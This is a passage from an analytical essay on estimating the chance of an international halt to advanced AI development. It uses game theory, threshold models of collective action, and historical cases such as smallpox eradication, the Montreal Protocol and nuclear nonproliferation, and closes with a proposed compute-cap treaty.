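| Survival with at least one condition missing | 70.5% | 0.5% |

At least one condition is missing in 77.5 percent of cases. Carlsmith would have to believe that humanity survives in 91 percent of those cases, and Soares that it survives in less than 1 percent. That difference would account for their whole disagreement, but neither chain estimates how often humanity survives when a condition is missing.

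The 0.5 percent is also indefensible. Soares gives an 85 percent chance that dangerous AI will be feasible by 2070, which leaves a 15 percent chance that it won't be. In that case humanity reaches 2070 without facing the danger, however hard alignment would have been and however careless the researchers were. If feasibility is unrelated to those two conditions, at least one of them is missing in 55 percent of these cases, or about 8 percent of all cases. Someone with Soares's overall view would therefore have to put the three conditions together at about 15 percent instead of 22.5. A halt that keeps anyone from building such AI could also let humanity survive without all three, and a forecaster would have to estimate that chance separately.

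## When the conditions are decisions by governments that watch one another

A government deciding whether to join a halt will look at which others have joined, and its own decision will affect those still undecided, whereas one coin toss has no effect on the next. Governments may also act alike because of a common cause, such as the same alarming evidence. Even without one, their influence on each other can make agreement by all of them far more likely than the product of their separate chances, or rule it out.

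### Two games

Whether one government's joining makes others more or less likely to join depends largely on what each gains by joining and by staying out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. In an assurance game, each player does better by cooperating only if enough others do.

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They had students in groups of five choose whether to contribute to a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, that all five would enjoy whether or not they contributed. They then linked the choice to trade, so that each player traded only with players who had made the same choice. The table gives one player's points in the version where trade was worth most.

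| Other players who contribute | Prisoner's dilemma: contribute | Prisoner's dilemma: hold out | Assurance game: contribute | Assurance game: hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns three points more by holding out than by contributing. If all five players hold out, each gets 17 points instead of the 22 they would get if all contributed. In the assurance game, a player who contributes alone gives up 15 points, but one who joins three other contributors gains three, and one who joins four gains nine. Players should therefore be more willing to contribute when more of the others already do. The game has two stable outcomes, one where everyone contributes and one where nobody does, because in both cases a player who switched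 alone would lose points.

### A hundred thresholds

People differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

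Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Someone still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter found a similar jump when the thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. No more than about six of the 100 people join until the standard deviation passes about 12.2, and then nearly all do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated random crowds at that critical standard deviation. A quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone, and the rest failed.

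The same reasoning applies to ten governments. Suppose each one's threshold is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, independently of the others. Each government then has a 36.6 percent chance of joining.

| Governments that join | If they watch one another | If each independently has a 36.6% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 48% | 7% |
| Two to nine | 28% | 93% |
| All ten | 24% | 0.004% |

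The average chance that a government joins is the same in both columns, but the chance that all ten join is more than 5,000 times as high when governments watch one another. The average gives the expected number of members but is very little help in estimating the chance of getting all ten.

The example optimistically assumes that every government would join if the other nine had. If "never joins" is added as an equally likely possibility for each government, the chance that all ten join falls from 24 to 9 percent. If one government is certain never to join, the chance is zero.

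Chains of this kind also break easily. Granovetter calculated what happens when crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. In 51 percent of cases nobody riots or only one person does, usually because nobody in the crowd would start. All 100 people riot in only about 2.7 percent. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in each person's behaviour makes large crowds much more predictable, because somebody eventually acts before their threshold is reached and fills the gap in the chain. In groups of ten, though, the outcome stayed almost as unpredictable. An AI halt probably depends on a number of governments closer to ten than to a hundred, so a forecaster would learn more from asking which government would go second than from estimating how willing the average government is.

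### How many states a plan needs

The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the trade experiment with Dannenberg, sorts global problems by how many countries have to help solve them. The last column of the table shows how much that number matters if ten countries each have an independent 20 percent chance of helping.

| Type of problem | Example | Countries needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
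| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Any one | 89% |
| Total effort | Limiting climate change | Enough of them, here six | 0.6% |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | All ten | 0.00001% |

Only weakest-link problems require every country to cooperate for prevention to succeed. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same title, Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much. A chain argument that required their cooperation would include two unnecessary steps.

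Countries may find it easier to cooperate on a weakest-link problem than on one that depends on total effort. According to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, each country gains by helping to eradicate a disease as long as all the others help, whereas each is tempted to leave cuts in emissions to others. Eradication is therefore much like an assurance game. Every step is necessary, but later steps become likely once earlier ones succeed. The main danger may be a country that cannot help, for instance because its government has collapsed.

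An AI halt fits another of Barrett's types, mutual restraint, in which countries must refrain from doing something. AI Impacts (2016) put a related problem in this group, stopping governments that develop superintelligent AI from keeping its benefits for themselves. Mutual restraint requires every country to comply, as a weakest-link problem does, only if a single violation is enough to cause the catastrophe. Bans on nuclear weapons have not been that fragile. Nine countries have the weapons, which makes the world more dangerous, but none has used one in war since 1945.

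Even if one violator could ruin an AI halt, the list would only need to include countries that can build the most advanced systems or could acquire that ability in time. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) likewise argues that broad cooperation must not obscure the responsibility of the leading developers and states, which have most of the leverage.

### Treaties that tie decisions together

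A country that acts first risks acting alone. Treaty drafters can remove much of that risk with an entry-into-force threshold, a rule that the treaty binds nobody until a certain number of countries have ratified it. The best threshold is the tipping point, the number of members at which the remaining countries gain by joining. In the assurance game above, the tipping point is three, because once three players are committed, each of the others gets at least 17 points for contributing and at most 14 for holding out. A higher threshold gives more countries the power to block the treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty must be ratified by all 44 states on a list, so any one of them can block it.

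Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a rule. Their groups voted four times on whether to adopt the trade link, with several rounds of play after each vote. In some groups, a single vote in favour was enough to adopt it, and everyone could then choose whether to contribute. In others, the link took effect only if the number of supporters reached the tipping point, and those supporters then had to contribute. The table shows the results when trade was worth less, which raised the tipping point to four players out of five.

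| Vote | Single vote enough: groups with the link | Their average contributions | Binding majority: groups with the link | Their average contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 85% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| 4 | 75% | 72% | 75% | 100% |

The binding rule made groups slower to adopt the link, but once a group had adopted it, nearly everyone contributed. Other groups that needed a majority but left supporters free to hold out did no better than with a single vote. The commitment seems to have mattered more than the number of votes. However, software enforced the commitment in the experiment, and nobody can enforce a treaty on a major power that way.

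A conditional pledge works on the same principle. A government promises to halt if certain others do, so it gives up little if they refuse. Ten governments could be far more likely to each make such a promise than to each stop alone. *Earth stewardship* describes how the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem if each nation prefers to do its part as long as a majority commits to doing the same. But the promises have to be believable. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that if countries are free to go back on their commitments, the promises are "cheap talk" and the original dilemma returns.

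Trade measures change the payoffs directly, as in the experiment, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used them. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Holdouts can also retaliate, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that a failed attempt at linkage could lead to a trade war.

### Rewards for staying out

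The simplest obstacle to agreement is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a voluntary pact could keep three members. Each would get 18 points, and anyone who left would get 17 if the other two then stopped contributing. But a fourth player would get 20 points for joining and 23 for staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg note that with these payoffs the pact would have three members however many countries there were.

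An AI halt could be harder still if, as the critic in the 2023 forum thread argued, the reward for staying out grows as others join. Each government's chance of joining, given that the earlier ones have joined, could then rise at first and later drop sharply. Suppose the first of ten governments has a 20 percent chance of joining, each of the next eight has a 90 percent chance once those before it have joined, and the last has a 10 percent chance. The chance that all ten join is about 0.9 percent. That is still some 84,000 times the critic's one in ten million, but most of the remaining difficulty comes from the last government.

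If that country's leaders think they could control a superintelligent AI, they will expect to gain enormously from building it. If they think the AI would kill them along with everyone else, they have no reason to build it, even if every rival has stopped. AI Impacts compares this with the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which arose partly because the powers all understood how serious a nuclear war would be. It suggests that a similar taboo could form around superintelligent AI if the powers trying to develop it understood its effects as well as they understood those of nuclear war.

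Shared fear is less likely to produce cooperation when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* draws on experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. The results suggest that fear may not lead people to cooperate unless they know the required amount to within a margin that lies between 10 and 30 percent. Nobody can locate the danger line for AI that precisely. A government could believe that superintelligence would be fatal and still think one more generation of models was safe.

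A government can also join and then cheat. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes incentives to ratify a treaty, to stay in it and to comply with it, so a forecaster who counts only signatures leaves out the last two. If each of ten members independently has a 5 percent chance of secretly breaking the rules, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. If inspectors catch four out of five violations in time, the chance that at least one goes undetected is under 10 percent.

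Inspections also affect which governments join, since a government that expects others to cheat secretly has less reason to stop its own work. Rivals may be able to develop the necessary inspection methods before they agree on a halt. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes verification research as one of the more suitable subjects for them to work on together.

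### Trying again before a deadline

Governments that fail to agree can usually try again. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Granovetter used this arithmetic to explain why larger cities might have more riots. If one crowd in ten produces a large riot, ten crowds have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. Ten attempts at a treaty, each with a one in ten chance of success, would also have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. But if each attempt takes four years and the danger is twelve years away, governments have time for only three, and the chance falls to 27 percent.

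Nobody knows the deadline for AI, so it is better to treat it as a risk that recurs after every failure. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and each failure brings a 10 percent chance that the catastrophe happens before the next attempt. Even with no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that agreement comes first is only 53 percent:

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.53

The attempts may also fail for the same reason. If there is a 50 percent chance that agreement is impossible, and otherwise each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the first attempt still has a 10 percent chance overall. Ten attempts then have a 45 percent chance of producing a success, instead of the 65 percent they would have if they were independent, and no number of attempts can raise the chance above 50 percent.

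Some failures also do more harm than others. In the experiment, groups that turned down the binding agreement at first often adopted it later. When groups adopted the link on a single vote and then failed to cooperate, they kept failing or gave up the link in 15 of 18 cases. If governments behave similarly, talks that end without a treaty may leave the chances of the next attempt about the same, while a treaty that collapses because members cheated could ruin those chances for years.

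### When people expect failure

In an assurance game, a player's best choice depends on what the player expects the others to do. Suppose a player in the game above thinks each of the other four has a 50 percent chance of contributing. Contributing is then worth 12 points on average and holding out 15, so the player holds out. At 75 percent, contributing is worth 17 and holding out 14, so the player contributes. The two choices are worth the same at 62.5 percent.

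If all five players believe the figure is 50 percent, nobody contributes, and the result seems to confirm their doubts. If all five believe it is 75 percent, everybody contributes, even though the payoffs are the same. A forecaster who predicted failure in the first group would have been right, but wrong to conclude that the players could not have cooperated.

There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind matter. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a player who expects the others to toss coins will prefer to vote against the binding agreement. In a questionnaire after the game, players who had never taken part in the linked game expected others to behave much the same with or without the link, while those who had taken part expected a difference. Their experience in the game may have shaped these beliefs, so the survey cannot show that pessimism caused anyone's vote.

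Governments could talk themselves out of a halt in the same way. If American officials are sure that China would refuse, they have little reason to propose one, and Chinese officials may reason the same way about the United States. Neither government then learns whether the other would have agreed. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. An observer could easily conclude that nobody was interested.

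Greater optimism would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where holding out earns three points more whatever the others do. If a doubter thinks the last holdout really would gain control of the planet, that is a claim about payoffs, and governments' becoming more hopeful would not make it false. But some doubters rely mainly on the fact that governments don't expect each other to agree. Those expectations could change quickly, for example if two of the largest powers publicly offered to stop on the same conditions.

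## What past efforts at coordinated prevention show

In 1966 Marcelino Candau, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), believed that eradicating a disease was impossible. His organisation was about to try it with smallpox, whose severe form killed a fifth or more of the people who caught it. Smallpox was spreading without fresh cases from abroad in 31 countries or territories, which had more than a billion people in total. All 31 had to eliminate it, because any place where it remained could reinfect the others. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all would succeed was only 3.8 percent. For a 50 percent chance overall, each would have needed a chance of nearly 98 percent.

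### Smallpox

People who doubted that smallpox could be eradicated had good evidence. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and one against malaria was failing at a cost that eventually passed $2.5 billion. Counting malaria as a fourth failure, Laplace's rule gives the next campaign a 1 in 6 chance of success. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes how WHO's members debated the plan for three days and approved its budget of $2.4 million a year with 60 votes, two more than it needed. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, recalls that the ten-year plan was at first "little more than a theoretical hope".

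The campaign began in January 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia on 26 October 1977, about ten months after the target date. The counts below come from *Lessons and Benefits* and *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, two chapters of a history of the campaign.

| Date | Countries or territories with endemic smallpox |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 31 |
| 1968 | 31 |
| 1969 | 23 |
| 1970 | 18 |
| September 1973 | 5 |
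| Late 1975 | 1 |
| November 1977 | 0 |

The 3.8 percent figure was too low partly because the countries shared the same tools. Henderson reported that perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccines meant for the campaign in 1967 were seriously substandard. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands began testing them, experts wrote a production manual, and by 1973 every vaccine met the standard. A cheap two-pronged needle and dried vaccine that survived tropical heat also helped everywhere. A worker could learn to use the needle in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day.

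For illustration, such tools might have a 75 percent chance of working well, in which case each country has a 98 percent chance of success, and a 25 percent chance of working badly, in which case each has a 66 percent chance. Each country's average chance of success is still 90 percent, but the chance that all 31 succeed is 40 percent.

Countries could also fail and try again. Smallpox returned to Bangladesh in 1972 with refugees from the civil war, and it also returned to Sudan, Iran, Iraq and Somalia. If each of the 31 countries had three independent attempts, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all would eventually succeed would be 97 percent. The real attempts were not independent, since a war or a weak health service could ruin several in a row. But a forecast that allowed each country only one attempt gave the chance that all would succeed the first time, which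 was much harder than succeeding eventually.

Health workers changed their methods as they learned. The 1966 smallpox plan combined mass vaccination with a search for outbreaks, and the searches proved how much they mattered in western and central Africa. The disease spread more slowly there than most people had thought, so teams could stop an outbreak by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people nearby. Seventeen of the region's 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years. In India, where local reports arrived too late to be useful, 130,000 health workers searched every village and eventually every house. India had its last case just over 18 months after the first search. In Indonesia, a single worker could locate outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it.

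These early successes were evidence that the methods worked, but they did not make every later step easy, because the easier countries had finished first. By late 1970 it was clear that the remaining countries would be far harder, and Henderson says that nobody was confident until 1975. A forecaster in 1970 had good reason to be more confident in the method but less optimistic about the average country still on the list.

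Some conditions that looked necessary for eradicating smallpox were not. Every country had to become free of the disease, but its government did not have to join WHO's programme. South Africa and Southern Rhodesia both got rid of smallpox without any official contact with WHO. A government that refused could also change its mind later, as India and Ethiopia did. India had ended its vaccination campaign in December 1966, when it was reporting more than a third of the world's cases, and Ethiopia had declined to start one in 1968.

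Smallpox was also an unusually good target. No animals carried it, survivors were immune for life, the rash made cases easy to recognise, and people without symptoms did not pass it on. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections and rejects the campaign as a template for others. Of these seven campaigns against human diseases, only the one against smallpox has succeeded. Health workers have been trying to eradicate polio and guinea worm since the 1980s and have not finished.

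### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, one of them recalls that they took the warning to politicians and reporters because they saw no other way to make society act. Governments agreed in 1985 to cooperate on the problem, and scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that year. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

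Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, in September 1987, before they had the full consent of industry. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont, a giant CFC producer, told the US Congress that year that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. DuPont's chairman wrote to the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The company had accepted the idea of an international limit in 1986, but did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. A doubter in the early 1980s could have listed industry's consent as one of six conditions for saving the ozone layer, along with scientific agreement, affordable substitutes, signatures from the main producers, signatures from poorer countries that wanted refrigerators, and compliance. Giving each condition a 50 percent chance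 would have put the overall chance of success at 1.6 percent, but industry's full consent was not needed before signing.

The treaty also helped produce the substitutes. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* concludes that the Protocol increased research and innovation on alternatives to the banned chemicals. A list that puts "industry develops substitutes" before "governments sign" would treat a result of the treaty as a precondition for it. Chemists already had some promising candidates, though, so governments were not relying on a completely new discovery.

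Governments could also start with partial cuts instead of agreeing on a complete ban. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut the main CFCs by about half before the end of the century. Members strengthened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when the evidence of harm was stronger and the alternatives to CFCs were better. Someone who had estimated only the chance of governments agreeing to a full ban in 1987 would have missed the possibility of reaching one in stages.

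The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a government that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Rich members agreed in 1990 to help poorer ones pay to phase out CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* attributes the treaty's success to these incentives and penalties, together with binding commitments and regular reports.

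Eventually 197 states and the European Union ratified the Protocol. If each state had independently had a 99 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 197 doing so would have been 14 percent. At 90 percent each, it would have been about one in a billion. But the decisions were far from independent, because the trade rules made staying out less attractive with every new member.

The ozone layer could also survive some cheating. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air, and emissions fell again once the violation became public. The violation probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery a little. Countries have phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

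### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared that the number of nuclear powers could grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to prevent this succeeded. More than sixty years later there are nine. His remark was a warning of what could happen if prevention failed, and governments went on to do a great deal to prevent it, yet people often cite the remark as a failed forecast.

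If the goal was for no other country to build a bomb, prevention failed within 19 months, when China tested one in October 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them. But prevention largely succeeded if the goal was to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Both results are consistent with the same odds. If 20 capable countries each independently have an 80 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all refrain is only 1.2 percent, but on average only four build the bomb.

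It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Nearly every state has joined, but most of them had never tried to build a bomb, and their restraint owes little to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty did not bind some of the countries that most wanted a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

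Other influences may have mattered as much as the treaty. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work, and its promises to defend its allies gave many of them less reason to want a bomb. The treaty most plausibly helped through inspections, which made secret work harder and gave governments some assurance about their neighbours. In 1992, for example, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. Even if there would have been 20 nuclear powers without any effort at prevention, the treaty is only one reason there are eleven fewer, along with alliances, pressure and the cost of the bomb.

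### A secret programme and a treaty with gaps

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme's scale, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. For about 15 years, anyone judging the treaty by its signatures would have counted the Soviet Union as a success.

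Yet the Soviet Union had proposed the smallpox campaign in 1958, and it donated more than 75 million doses of vaccine in 1967 alone. Anyone who assumed the Soviet government was equally trustworthy on smallpox and biological weapons would therefore have been wrong about one of them. The government cooperated openly against a disease that threatened everyone, but cheated on biological weapons, where it expected a military advantage and nobody could check.

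The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed in another way. Enough countries ratified it for it to take effect in 2005, and those that stayed in met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits from others. Global emissions of greenhouse gases still rose. The treaty set no limits for China and other developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Multiplying the chances of ratification and compliance would have been a reasonable way to forecast whether the treaty would be carried out, but carrying it out was not enough to achieve its purpose. Participation is still a problem for climate treaties. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, a later treaty, took effect on 27 January 2026.

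### How often treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on treaties in general. Steven Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of these reported results in enough detail to combine statistically. His colleague Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

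Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average. A few may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic rewards and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

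The team also compared treaties of different designs. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to work better, and effects were larger at signing than after ratification. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by enforcement and by number of countries, which makes it less likely that those two patterns were chance findings picked out after the researchers saw the data.

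The finding about oversight does not necessarily conflict with the Soviet case, where the lack of inspections did so much harm. Oversight in many treaties means that a committee reads governments' own reports, which is much weaker than sending inspectors into a laboratory. The finding about enforcement is hard to interpret because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to an unpopular treaty would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

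The study does not provide a success rate for treaties, and "mostly failed" can't be turned into a failure rate. To combine results on topics as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a result differs from zero. A small effect in a very large study can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties may show no effect because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. The headline of Down To Earth's *More harm than good* goes further than the evidence, since an average effect not clearly different from zero does not show net harm.

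The 53 treaties are also a small, non-random sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. The average effect can be near zero even if a few treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, were outstanding successes. The study is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will work, but it helps little in estimating the chance that a particular treaty will.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

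In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take major advances and large investment. The danger is also uncertain. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers think the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

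By 2026 the warning had reached governments, and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers had said that mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences. That July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating them, and on 28 September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the problem. Proposals include refusing to fund the work, screening orders for synthetic DNA and unusual ingredients, and restricting AI systems that could help create mirror cells. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want to ban such research or at least restrict it heavily.

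The biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, so the rules have to allow useful chemistry and still stop work towards a living mirror cell. The Biological Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution could already provide a legal basis for screening DNA orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But governments would have to agree that these require screening, which is unlikely to be easy at present, and a supplier in any country without screening could undermine screening elsewhere.

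The outlook depends heavily on how many laboratories are able to do the work. If 20 could create a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of never doing so, the chance that none would is 82 percent. With 200 laboratories, it falls to 13 percent. Early restrictions could limit the number of capable laboratories as well as discourage each one. It is too early to count the effort as a success, because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium, so laboratories have given up little by holding back.

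### Choosing comparable cases

Smallpox, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons count as successes, and the Soviet weapons programme and Kyoto as failures. This 60 percent success rate may not hold for such efforts in general, because people remember striking cases and successes are easier to celebrate. Suppose that 10 of 100 efforts succeed, and that people remember 80 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures. They will remember eight successes and four or five failures, and conclude that nearly two in three efforts succeed. The bias can also make success seem rarer than it is, since hardly anyone remembers a danger that people dealt with before it became serious.

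Past failures also give little support to chain arguments. Someone who multiplies enough doubtful steps will predict failure every time, whatever the facts of the case. They would have been right about the Kyoto Protocol but wrong about smallpox eradication.

A base rate also depends on which cases a forecaster considers comparable. For disease campaigns, one success in seven gives a 22 percent chance that the next will succeed under Laplace's rule. Adding rinderpest, a cattle disease officially declared eradicated in 2011, raises the chance to 30 percent. Both figures are defensible, but neither is much use for forecasting efforts to control weapons, because governments can benefit from having weapons and don't benefit from epidemics in their own cattle.

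The cases above differ in ways that probably matter more than the fact that they all involved many countries.

| Effort | What countries had to give up | How others could check | What one violator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Modest amounts of money and staff time | Look for the rash | Reinfect other countries |
| CFCs | A product with substitutes | Trade records and air samples | Delay the recovery |
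| Nuclear weapons | A powerful weapon | Inspections, and signs of test explosions | Threaten its rivals |
| Biological weapons | A secret weapon | Hardly at all | Start an epidemic |
| Greenhouse gases | Cheap energy | Fuel records and emission reports | Little, unless it is a large emitter |
| Mirror bacteria | A line of research | Partly, by screening orders | Possibly cause a global catastrophe |

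Trade treaties are a poor comparison for most coordinated prevention efforts. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in whether the others comply. A government that abuses its own citizens does no comparable harm to other members of a human rights treaty, so they have less reason to act. In disarmament, every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies, which is why independent inspections are so important. The good record of trade treaties is therefore weak evidence that a disarmament treaty would work.

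Commercial value explains much of the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto. CFCs were a small part of the economy, few companies made them, and some of those companies could sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Nuclear weapons have little commercial value, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members keep nuclear power. None of the three successes required countries to give up something with both great commercial and great military value, as a halt to the most advanced AI would.

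A forecaster can start from a rough base rate and adjust it for such differences. Say the base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If a quarter of the successful efforts and three quarters of the failures involved something of great commercial value, that feature divides the odds by three, to 1 to 12, or a 7.7 percent chance. If high cost showed the same pattern, dividing the odds by three again would give 2.7 percent, but it would largely count the same difficulty twice, because most of these efforts are costly because they require giving up something valuable. With so few past cases, nobody can measure exactly how much the two features overlap.

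## Estimating the chance of an international halt to advanced AI

The chance of an international halt to advanced AI depends on what a halt would require. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that sets out these requirements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

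Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the total number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an AI model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Together, those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

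A chain argument against a halt would list about seven conditions from this plan.

| Condition | Does a halt require it? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept that AI could kill everyone | Probably not | Fear of cyberattacks, unemployment or a rival's AI |
| The United States and China consent | Yes, for now | Nothing, though they could agree without a treaty |
| Governments control the chips | Yes, with today's training methods | Destroying the chips |
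| Each side can check on the other | Yes, in some form | Spying, in place of inspections |
| Other countries comply | Only those that could catch up | Export controls |
| The halt lasts | Yes, but nobody knows how long | Several shorter halts |
| Researchers use the time well | No | A permanent ban |

Unlike the rest, the last condition isn't needed for the halt itself. Governments could keep a halt in force for decades even if researchers learned nothing about making AI safe. But unless the halt were permanent, it would then only postpone the catastrophe.

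### How worried leaders are

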